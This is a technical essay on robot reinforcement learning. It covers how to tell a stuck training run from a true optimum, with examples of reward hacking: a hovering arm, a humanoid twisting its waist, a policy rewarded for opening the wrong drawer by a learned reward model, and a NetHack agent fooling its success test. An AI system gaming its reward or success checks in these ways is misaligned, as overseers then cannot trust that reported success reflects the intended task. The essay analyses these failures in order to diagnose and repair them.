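In a webinar for the robotics company Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin called the standard deviation the most important figure to log, ahead of rewards and success. It should shrink during training without reaching zero, because a value that fails to settle means the policy has not learned what its actions do. This is a useful test for broken training, but it would not catch the standing robot, whose standard deviation would shrink as he recommends.

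Morgenstein also warned that stiff joint controllers reduce exploration. The controller acts like a spring that pulls each joint towards its target position. If the motor can produce 40 newton-metres and the stiffness is 200 newton-metres per radian, the motor reaches its limit when the target is 0.2 radians away. Targets 0.3 and 0.6 radians away then produce the same torque, so the algorithm learns nothing from the difference. His rule of thumb is to set the stiffness so that the motor reaches its limit only when the joint is at one end of its range and the target is at the other. For the same motor and a range of 2 radians, that means a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian.

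Simply adding noise has its own risks. In *FORGE* (2026), a study of a humanoid that walks and handles objects, the reward collapsed late in training when the researchers removed the limits on the standard deviation of the policy's corrections to a basic walking controller. *GPO* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the range of actions early in training, when most large movements are useless, and widens it later. It reports consistently better performance with this schedule, which suggests that ordinary training had settled below what the robots could do.

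### Robots that got stuck

Coholich, Murtaza and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to hit a sequence of footstep targets. Their reward also encouraged the robot to keep its feet on targets it had already reached, and discouraged slipping and jerky actions. A robot can maximize all three of these terms by standing still, so they added a reward for the phase of the gait in which the feet swing forward, scaled by how fast the gait cycle runs.

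Robots trained to get up after a fall can also learn to stay down. In *Learning to Recover* (2025), a baseline policy for a robot with wheels on its legs adjusted its joints and height but never turned its body upright, which the researchers describe as a local optimum. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026) discourages robots from lying idle by ending the episode with a penalty after more than 10 seconds of contact with the ground.

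In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, to climb on to platforms between 55 and 85 centimetres high. A climb counted as a success if the robot's lower body ended above the platform's edge and its centre of mass was past it. With their own reward, which penalises every step that does not improve on the robot's best progress so far, the robot succeeded in 98.8 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. When they replaced this with a standard reward for matching a commanded speed and kept the other settings, training partly optimised the new reward, but the robot stayed stuck at the platform's edge.

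The reward weights help to explain why. At each step the robot could earn 15 points for survival, up to 4 for matching the forward speed and up to 4 for matching the turning rate. If the command is 0.5 metres per second straight ahead, a motionless robot still gets 1.5 points for speed and all 4 for turning, for a total of 20.5 out of 23, or 89 per cent, before penalties. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, it gets 83 per cent. If the episode ends early, the robot loses 800 points and all the survival points that would have followed. A stuck run can therefore come close to the highest possible reward, so a reward near that maximum does not show that the robot has learned to follow commands.

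Two other rewards, both given for movement towards the goal, led the robot to retreat abruptly from the edge and then advance slowly again. Wang and colleagues call this a local optimum too, but that is doubtful for one of the two rewards. The robot received it for every small advance, but no longer received it after climbing up. Shuttling back and forth may therefore have earned more than finishing, which would be a fault in the reward.

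A preference for safety over movement can also persist on a real robot. In *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), a small humanoid sometimes ignored its speed command when it detected a ledge or a dangerous change in height. The researchers interpret this as a learned safety behaviour, which is probably right near a ledge, but on a flat floor the same preference would make the robot stand still.

### Telling a stuck run from a true ceiling

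The most convincing sign that a run is stuck is another behaviour that earns more under the same reward. For the standing robot, a hand-written controller that shuffles at 0.3 metres per second and never falls would earn 1,600, which would show that the run is stuck.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a check of this kind for a simulated robot arm that has to avoid pillars. The arm could have passed over the pillars, but every trained policy went between them. To test whether training had missed a better route, the researchers scripted 75 paths over the top for each of 12 goals and scored the best collision-free ones with the same reward. Under one version of the reward, the scripted paths averaged 2.24 and the learned policies averaged 3.27. The learned policies also scored higher under the other two versions.

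This supports the learned route, but as the researchers rightly say, it does not prove global optimality, because a better path may lie outside the family they searched. Despite the averages, a scripted path earned more than the learned policy on one to three of the 12 goals, so the policy could have earned more there. A poorly written reference can also make a policy look better than it is. If the hand-written shuffle fell after 100 steps, it would score below 1,000, and standing still would look optimal.

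The reference also has to use the same reward. The successful climber in *APEX* proves that the robot can climb, but not that climbing earns more of the speed-matching reward. Scoring the climber with that reward would show whether the robot at the edge was stuck or had found the behaviour with the highest reward. A rival method's success rate is weaker evidence. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a PPO baseline succeeded on stairs in 89.9 per cent of trials but never on stepping stones, gaps or beams, while the new method exceeded 92 per cent on all four. The terrain was passable, but the baseline may have lacked something that the new method had, in which case no amount of searching would have helped it.

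Developers can also repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the noise. If four runs level off at 1,000 and a fifth at 2,950, the four are stuck. Developers should plot the runs separately, because the average would show a plateau at 1,390, where none of the runs levelled off.

Agreement between seeds proves much less. If one run in ten escapes a local optimum, five runs will all get stuck 59 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring that below 5 per cent. At the speed Rudin and colleagues reported, 29 runs would take less than ten hours, but larger tasks need far longer. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues allowed two retries with new seeds after a failed phase. At the same one-in-ten rate, at least one of the three attempts would escape only 27 per cent of the time. Runs with different seeds also share the same reward, sensors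 and starting poses. In Zhou and colleagues' one-leg experiment, two versions lacked information about the centre of mass, which more seeds would not have supplied.

Plotting each reward term separately takes almost no effort, and it would clearly show that the standing robot earns 1,000 points for staying upright and none for speed. *RDA* (2026), which presents a system for designing rewards, gives an illustrative example of a humanoid whose reward for forward speed stays high at 0.78 while its posture reward drops to 0.38, because it has started to crawl. However, a low term does not prove that the run is stuck, since the best policy may have to sacrifice one term for another.

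Separate plots can also reveal that training has not finished. Morgenstein explains that the total usually levels off once the robot has learned the large task rewards, while the small penalties for rough movement keep shrinking. If task rewards add up to 3,000 and penalties shrink from 30 to 10, the total rises by only 0.7 per cent, which is a plateau under a 1 per cent rule. He advises training two to five times longer than seems necessary, to get smoother movement on the real robot. That is good advice for a robot that already walks, but it would not teach the standing robot to walk.

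If these checks suggest that learning is stuck, the developer can restart training with an easier version of the task and gradually make it harder, which is called a curriculum. Morgenstein described how a colleague trained Spot, a four-legged robot, to run at over 5 metres per second by first limiting the target speed to 1 metre per second and then raising the limit. For rough ground, his rule of thumb is to move the robot to harder terrain when it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time and back to easier terrain when it succeeds less than 50 per cent of the time.

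Physical support can serve the same purpose. In *ELEVATE* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot learned to rear up against a wall while artificial springs held its body. Each time its success rate exceeded 60 per cent, the program reduced the springs' stiffness by a fifth, until they were gone. For the invented robot, support that cut the risk of a fall at 0.5 metres per second from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the return from 200 to about 1,265, so from the start of training, walking would yield a higher return than standing. The developer would still have to test the final policy without support, because the robot might go back to standing once the springs were gone.

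A restart that ends at the old level does not prove that a higher level is impossible. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the robot both for reaching unfamiliar situations (a curiosity reward) and for completing the climb. The robot explored many irrelevant positions and never learned to climb, although the climb was possible.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts Lehman and Stanley's 2011 argument that pursuing reward too directly leads to local optima, and that low-scoring states can be stepping stones to success. Ending an episode at every fall removes some of those stepping stones, though it also saves computing time and keeps the algorithm from penalizing good early steps for what happens on the ground. *AI Finds A Way* also describes an experiment by Batra and colleagues in which a simulated humanoid trained without this cut-off fell over immediately and learned to push itself forward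 on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

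## The objection that the reward may pay for the wrong behaviour

A robot can also fail at its task when the training algorithm works well. The algorithm finds a policy with a very high return, perhaps the highest possible, but that policy doesn't do the task, and the reward function scores it above one that does. New random seeds or an easier curriculum won't help, because a better search only finds the wrong behaviour more reliably.

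### An arm that hovers

Suppose a robot arm has to put an object in a tray. Each episode starts with the gripper close to the object and lasts at most 200 steps. The designer gives the arm 1 point for every step in which the gripper is near the object, to keep the object within reach, and 100 points for placing the object, which ends the episode. An arm that places the object at step 60 earns 60 + 100 = 160 points, while an arm that hovers next to the object for all 200 steps earns 200.

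The training reward climbs to 200 and levels off, but the success rate is zero because the policy hovers instead of placing the object. Comparing the policy with a hand-written controller revealed the standing robot's failure in the previous section, but the same comparison is misleading here. A hand-written placing movement earns 40 points less than hovering, so the comparison would suggest that training had gone well.

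If the arm places the object at step $t$ for a bonus of $B$, it earns $t + B$, which beats hovering only if $B > 200 - t$. For a placement at step 60, the bonus must exceed 140 if every attempt succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise knocks the object out of reach, the expected return is $60 + pB$, and the bonus must exceed $140/p$. An arm that succeeds once in ten attempts would need a bonus of more than 1,400 points to earn more on average by trying than by hovering.

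A larger bonus does not make the arm place the object sooner either. With a bonus of 150, a placement at step 60 earns 210 points and one at step 150 earns 300. If the policy can detect how much time is left, it scores highest by hovering until the last moment and then placing the object, whatever the size of the bonus.

These totals are undiscounted. The bonus has to exceed about 131 points with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, but only about 75 with a factor of 0.99. At 0.99, the original bonus of 100 would therefore be enough, and the plotted return would fall from 200 to 160 as the arm switched from hovering to completing its task.

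### When two rewards disagree

To call a behaviour reward hacking, one needs a second yardstick besides the reward that the designer wrote. Researchers call the written reward the proxy and the measure of what the designer wants the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

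$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If $J_1$ is the arm's success rate and $J_2$ is its return, hovering has $J_1 = 0$ and $J_2 = 200$, while placing has $J_1 = 1$ and $J_2 = 160$. The pair is hackable because hovering has a higher return than placing but a lower success rate.

Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those are worth more together. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it scores some unequal outcomes the same but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

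That robot either cleans a room or doesn't. When a policy can adjust its action probabilities continuously, a proxy reward can omit much less without doing harm. For the set of all such policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and the reward function sets the weights. Outside those two cases, some small change in behaviour always raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when the set includes only policies that are close to the best under the proxy.

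For a finite set of policies, such as the checkpoints saved in one run, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. But the theorem does not guarantee that the designer's own reward is unhackable.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts tiny reversals and behaviours that training would never discover. They write that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice with some care. Their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. So the theorem gives no estimate of how often a robot arm will hover, but it does show that a designer can rarely rule out a reversal just by looking for a simpler reward.

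Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy that is best under the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Provided the correlation holds, a hovering arm counts as hacking if the reference is a hand-written controller that places the object in 30 per cent of its attempts, but not if the reference is an untrained arm that never places the object, because hovering is no worse. This definition fits a developer's decision better because it depends on whether training has made the robot worse than something already available.

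### Hints that leave the ranking alone

The designer of the hovering arm only wanted to give it a hint. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add hints to a reward without changing which policies are best, a method called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, usually higher for states closer to the goal. On each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the robot receives an extra reward of

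$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero after the episode ends, the extra reward totals $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts the returns of all policies equally and leaves their order unchanged.

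Suppose the arm now starts away from the object, and the designer replaces the point per step with a potential of 50 near the object and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the arm gains 50 points when it reaches the object, gains nothing by staying there, and loses the 50 points when it leaves or the episode ends. An arm that places the object finishes with 100 points, and one that only hovers finishes with 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the arm also loses half a point for each step it hovers.

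If the program omits the final deduction when time runs out, the hovering arm keeps its 50 points. That is still less than 100, but with a potential of 150, hovering would again score higher.

Shaping would also remove any gain from moving back and forth, because each retreat would subtract the reward that the advance had added. The robot at the platform's edge in *APEX* may have been moving back and forth in this way. But shaping only preserves the original reward's ranking of behaviours. If the arm gets its 100 points for dropping the object anywhere on the table, the shaped reward contains the same mistake.

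### Faults in rewards for real tasks

Robotics researchers have seen such mistakes for years. Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated arm to stack one toy brick on another and rewarded it for the height of the brick's underside. The arm turned the brick over instead of stacking it. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017), people watched pairs of video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and the algorithm turned their choices into a reward. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that a robot hand meant to grasp objects learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to hold the object. The team solved this by adding visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

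Rewards that do not come from a person can also go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* also describes an attempt by Dennis and colleagues to train a robot controller on automatically generated challenges. Two policies attempted each challenge, and a third program, which could disturb the robot with forces, received more reward when a designated policy outscored the other by a wider margin. The program appeared to distinguish between the policies, and it applied stronger forces to the one that was supposed to lose. This widened the gap in scores without producing useful challenges. The researchers never fully established how the program told the two policies apart.

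Training reward can rise while agents learn the wrong behaviour. When Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II, reward went up and the researchers believed that training was going well. They then looked at the behaviour and found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them, which handed their units over to the game's own, quite competent, computer player.

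A person watching these agents would soon notice that something was wrong. The faults Bora (2026) found in *Beyond Reward Hacking* are easier to miss. Bora trained a policy to control ten leg joints and the waist of a simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall and 69 kilograms. Bora used PPO on a laptop and trained the same policy through four stages, for about 13,500 updates in total.

For rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist, because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. The new policy twisted its waist to the joint's limit of 45 degrees and held it there on every step. Its logged figures still looked better than those of the corrected policy, with an average reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8 per cent of episodes against 5.3 per cent. The rewards are not strictly comparable, because the correction changed the reward function, but judging success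 only by whether the robot fell would also have ranked the twisted policy higher.

Bora explains this by noting that a joint's position affects the return slightly even if no reward term mentions it, for example by making balance a little easier. If turning the joint further always increases the return, the joint goes to its limit. A modest penalty prevents this. Suppose twisting the waist adds 0.1 points per radian to the return and the penalty is $\mu q^2$ for an angle $q$. The best angle is then $0.1/(2\mu)$ radians. With $\mu = 0.5$, this is about 6 degrees, and the waist reaches its limit only if $\mu$ is below about 0.064. In the final version, Bora instead gave the policy a target angle for the waist and rewarded it for matching that angle.

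A second fault was that Bora's policy crept forward whenever the commanded speed was zero. This came from the standard reward for matching a commanded speed, the same kind of bell curve that Zhong and colleagues used. When the command is to stand still, a robot drifting at speed $v$ receives $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 metres per second, a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second receives 0.85 out of a possible 1.

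The cause is that a bell curve is flat at its peak. Let $g(v)$ be everything else that drifting does to the return, and suppose that a slight drift helps a little, so that $g'(0) > 0$. The slope of the total at zero speed is then

$$\frac{d}{dv}\Bigl[e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v)\Bigr]_{v=0} = 0 + g'(0) > 0$$

So some drift always earns more than standing still, however small the extra reward for drifting. If drifting earns an extra 0.4 points for each metre per second of speed, the robot earns the most at about 0.05 metres per second, which would carry it a metre in 20 seconds. A narrower bell curve makes the drift smaller but cannot remove it.

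To fix this, Bora subtracted a penalty $\lambda|v|$ from the reward whenever the command was zero. The slope at zero then becomes $g'(0) - \lambda$, so standing still is a local maximum if $\lambda$ exceeds $g'(0)$. With $\lambda$ = 1.5, the measured drift was between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. The mathematics holds for any robot with such a reward, but the measurements come from one simulated robot and one training seed, so they don't show how common or large these faults are elsewhere.

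### A learned reward that opened the wrong drawer

Because rewards are hard to write by hand, some developers instead use a trained model that uses camera images and an instruction to score how well the robot did. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies training that optimises such a score, and reports a failure that a developer could miss even while measuring the success rate.

Their main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. The policy had already learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts. The researchers then trained it further with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. The reward was the success probability that a model called Robometer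 assigned after seeing eight images from the episode. For comparison, they also trained the policy using the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer was open as the reward. They repeated each kind of training five times and tested every resulting policy in the same 512 simulated situations.

Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is well within the margin of error. Training with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

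The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials on the robot, which for the trained policies were 40 trials for each of three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
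| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other drawers reset | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

After Robometer training, the real robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it completed its task. The 14.2-point gap between Robometer and the simulator's record has a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. None of these policies would be fit for use, since even the best failed four out of five trials.

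Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes on average. Among the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures, in which the robot mostly achieved very little, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, and opening the wrong drawer scored far above most of the alternatives.

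Luo and colleagues describe this with a standard formula for training that penalises distance from the starting policy. If $p_0(\tau)$ is the probability of an attempt $\tau$ before training and $r(\tau)$ its score, the best policy under this penalty produces the attempt with probability

$$p(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the overall average. As a rough illustration, suppose every attempt received the average score for its type and $\beta$ were 0.5. Successes would then rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, which is close to what the researchers measured.

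The usual check on a reward model would not have revealed this. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But in 352 of the 424 failures, the robot opened neither drawer far enough, which made them easy to tell from successes. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54 per cent, barely better than chance. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Its scores apparently reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

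The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so it can predict the problem before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube on a block while a second cube stood nearby. They predicted that Robometer training would make the arm stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

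The prediction requires 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 episodes for one training run. It was correct in all nine studies where the researchers tried it, although they made two of the predictions after training. Someone also has to think of the relevant mistake in advance, because the attempts have to be sorted into types. For example, a robot that damaged the cabinet while opening the right drawer would count as a success.

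### When more optimisation makes things worse

Robometer training improved the robot in some ways while making it worse in others. In other cases, the true reward rises, then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote faulty rewards for several simulated environments and, according to Skalse and colleagues, found reward hacking in five of nine settings. The true reward sometimes collapsed suddenly, and more capable agents exploited the faults more.

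The proportion of five in nine is a poor estimate of how common such faults are, because Pan and colleagues built the rewards to study them. The sudden collapses matter more for deciding when to stop training. A weak policy may do the task only because it has not yet found a behaviour that earns more reward. If a developer trains a larger network or trains for longer, reward may jump to a new plateau because the robot has stopped doing its task. A result from one training run therefore can't be assumed to hold for a longer run with the same reward.

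This suggests stopping before the plateau. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied when that would help in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They used small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended in more of the other to make increasingly inaccurate proxies. They then computed policies that optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward peaked and then declined.

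Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes every policy a point in a space with many dimensions. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Optimisation first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction until it meets a face of the solid, and then has to follow that face. The new direction may still increase the proxy reward but reduce the true reward.

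Suppose the true reward points at most $\theta$ degrees away from the proxy. A step at an angle of $\varphi$ degrees to the proxy is then certain not to lower the true reward only if

$$\varphi + \theta \le 90^\circ$$

If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, optimisation should stop when its direction is more than 60 degrees from the proxy's. At 60 degrees, each step still raises the proxy half as much as an equal step in the proxy's direction, so the reward curve would still be rising. On a plateau, no available step raises the proxy, so the angle is 90 degrees or more. Training can safely continue that far only if $\theta$ is zero, meaning the proxy already ranks all policies correctly.

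Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to derive a stopping rule that provably prevents the decline. In their tests, the true reward never dropped under this rule, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average.

The rule requires a known limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and a designer who could calculate that limit would already know a good deal about the true reward. The rule also assumes finitely many states and actions, while a legged robot's joint angles vary continuously. In these experiments, stronger optimisation meant a less random policy computed with full knowledge of the environment, which is different from running PPO for more hours. The rewards were also drawn at random, so they are probably a poor guide to how often a carefully written reward fails. The lesson for robots is that an imperfect reward can do most of its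 damage in the last stretch before the plateau.

Early stopping would not have solved the drawer problem, because it would have reduced successes as well as wrong-drawer failures. Both rose from the first checkpoint that Luo and colleagues evaluated, and wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point.

### Could a better reward solve the problem?

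Defenders of reward-based stopping can reasonably reply that all these cases involve a faulty reward, and that a plateau becomes informative again once the designer corrects it. Several of the repairs described here took little effort and worked well. Bora's penalty for drifting is a single extra term, and potential-based shaping stops the arm from collecting extra reward by hovering.

Luo and colleagues also repaired Robometer's reward without labelled data. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place, re-rendered the images and had Robometer score them. The starting policy's wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all its attempts, so training no longer reinforced them. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained on the simulator's record (see table). In the stacking arrangement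 that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and the wrong stacks disappeared. A simpler repair, cancelling the reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawers because successful attempts also nudged other objects.

However, the researchers knew what to repair only because they had measured the robot's behaviour separately from the reward. Bora's log showed a higher reward and fewer falls while the waist was jammed against its limit. A repair can also open a new loophole. Suppose the designer of the arm replaces the point for being near the object with a penalty of 1 per step, to make the arm hurry, and ends the episode if the object falls off the table. Placing the object at step 60 now earns 40 points, hovering loses 200, and knocking the object off the table at step 5 loses only 5. If failed attempts at placing also end at step 60, the arm has to succeed in more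 than 55 per cent of its attempts for trying to earn more on average than knocking the object away.

The most thorough fix is to reward only success, so that the robot gets no reward for hovering. Luo and colleagues did this in their stacking comparison, and wrong stacks disappeared. But they started from a policy that already succeeded in almost a fifth of its attempts. Such a policy produces more than 20 successes to learn from in a round of 126 episodes. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would produce about one success every eight rounds. Designers added hints to avoid this slow exploration.

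Even a success signal can contain a loophole. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to play the dungeon game NetHack. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, and it reached an unprecedented success rate of 40 per cent without leaving the first level. The agent ate a mould that made it hallucinate, which changed the appearance of nearby monsters at random until one looked like the Oracle. The success test checked only what appeared next to the agent. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, so years of apparently sound results would not have revealed the loophole.

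A reward for success alone also doesn't measure how the robot moves. An arm that slams the object into the tray gets the same reward as one that sets it down gently, although slamming may wear out the gears. Designers therefore tend to add terms for effort, smoothness and joint limits, and each added term can again outweigh the reward for the task. On a real robot, someone also has to judge whether each training episode succeeded, which means 5,040 judgements in a run like those of Luo and colleagues. A simulator can judge success automatically from the positions of the objects, whether or not the success criterion is part of the reward.

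## The case for a separate test of task success in simulation

A developer can use the reward only for training and judge the finished policy by how often it completes the task in simulation from many different starting situations. The developer would run this test when the reward plateaus, and switch on the real robot only if the policy passes.

Testing task success in simulation can be cheap. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) gave a simulated two-armed robot 200 attempts to pick up a box and place it inside a circle. The test took 38 minutes on eight rented graphics processors and cost 3.49 US dollars. They also trained the same policy three times from recorded demonstrations, changing only the random seed. Two of the policies had almost the same error on demonstrations kept out of training, 0.0148 and 0.0152, yet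 one succeeded in 11.8 per cent of its attempts and the other in 2.6 per cent. This error measures imitation, not reward, but a developer who relied on it would have seen little difference between the two policies.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed advice on how to run such tests. The advice is for physical robots but, according to the paper, also applies to simulation. Some of it is easier to follow there, because a simulator can repeat conditions exactly and a program can score every attempt.

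### Writing the success criterion

The criterion has to specify, before the test begins, whether each possible outcome counts as a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two of the three researchers present considered this a failure and the third a success. A better criterion would have required the robot to pour all the ice into the sink and return the cup to the table without tipping it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of the behaviour write the criterion and that someone else score the attempts, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in it.

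*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a large study of robot arms, uses a program to score the simulated attempts. The program checks conditions such as whether the centre of an apple is within a small distance of the centre of a bin.

The developer should write the success criterion independently of the reward. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, argues that a quantity the policy optimises cannot also be used to judge the policy. This holds when the quantity is an indirect measure of success. In one of the survey's examples, a policy rewarded for copying a human motion earned the most reward if it never touched the object, because contact disturbed the motion. A test that measured similarity to the motion would have favoured the same behaviour. The argument is too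 strong when the quantity is the task itself. If a robot is rewarded for putting a box on a mark, a test can still fairly count how often the box ends up there.

Averages make poor criteria because they can hide a large error in one place. Bora trained a simulated humanoid to lift one leg by following a reference motion. The training program made the reference motion larger whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The logged error was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, about 4 degrees, so the program enlarged the motion at every opportunity. But the hip that should have lifted the leg was missing its target by 59 degrees.

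The arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that one of $J$ joints misses by $e$ during a fraction $\rho$ of the motion, and that all other errors are at most $\epsilon$. The average error is then at most

$$\frac{\rho\, e}{J} + \epsilon$$

When one of ten joints is off by 59 degrees (1.03 radians) for 30 per cent of the motion, it adds only 0.03 radians to the average error. With no error in the other joints, the average would exceed the limit only if the hip were off by more than 8.3 radians, which is over a full turn and physically impossible.

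Requiring the robot not to fall did not help either, since a robot that keeps both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall. Bora proposes using the largest error among the joints that the motion moves. It also proposes requiring the raised foot to carry less than 1 newton for part of the swing and to reach a minimum height.

A criterion can also be impossible to meet. At one point, Bora required the foot to be off the ground for 50 per cent of the swing, although it was off the ground for only about 30 per cent in the reference motion at half size. A developer can catch both kinds of mistake by first checking that a simple controller known to do the task passes and that one that does nothing fails.

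In Kshirsagar and Rypkema's test, a robot that did nothing would have scored 2.5 per cent, because in five of the 200 scenes the box started directly above the circle and the simulator recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds. Five of one policy's ten recorded successes came from these scenes. The researchers excluded the five scenes and reported results for the remaining 195.

### An example: getting up after a fall

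Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, trained a Unitree H1-2 humanoid to withstand pushes and get up after falls. They trained it in one simulator, Isaac Lab, and also tested it in another, MuJoCo. For the MuJoCo test, they wrote a criterion with four conditions. The robot's centre of mass must rise above 0.85 metres and stay there for at least one second, with a vertical speed below 0.1 metres per second and the torso within 72 degrees of vertical. If $h$ is the height of the centre of mass and $\varphi$ the tilt of the torso, an attempt succeeds if there is a time $t_0$ such that

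$$h(t) > 0.85, \quad |\dot h(t)| < 0.1, \quad \varphi(t) \le 72^\circ \quad \text{for all } t \text{ from } t_0 \text{ to } t_0 + 1$$

Each condition rules out a different kind of false success, but also leaves something open:

| Condition | Rules out | Still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of mass above 0.85 m | Lying, sitting, crouching low | Leaning on the hands, if the body is high enough |
| Held for 1 second | Jumps and bounces | The start of a slow fall |
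| Vertical speed below 0.1 m/s | Rising or sinking quickly | Walking or sliding sideways |
| Torso within 72° of vertical | A torso that is upside down or almost horizontal | A deep forward bend |

The one-second holding time excludes any jump, because the robot's centre of mass would have to rise another 1.2 metres to stay above 0.85 metres for that long in free flight. The speed limit excludes a robot that sinks from 1 metre at 0.15 metres per second, which would otherwise stay above the height limit for the full second. The tilt limit is generous, since a torso at 72 degrees is only 18 degrees from horizontal.

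One second is rather short for detecting a fall. As a rough model, treat the robot as a rigid pole with its mass 0.95 metres above the ground, initially at rest. If the mass starts 1 centimetre to one side of the balance point, after one second it will be about 12 centimetres away and sinking at about 5 centimetres per second. The robot would pass while falling over, but a two-second hold would exclude it.

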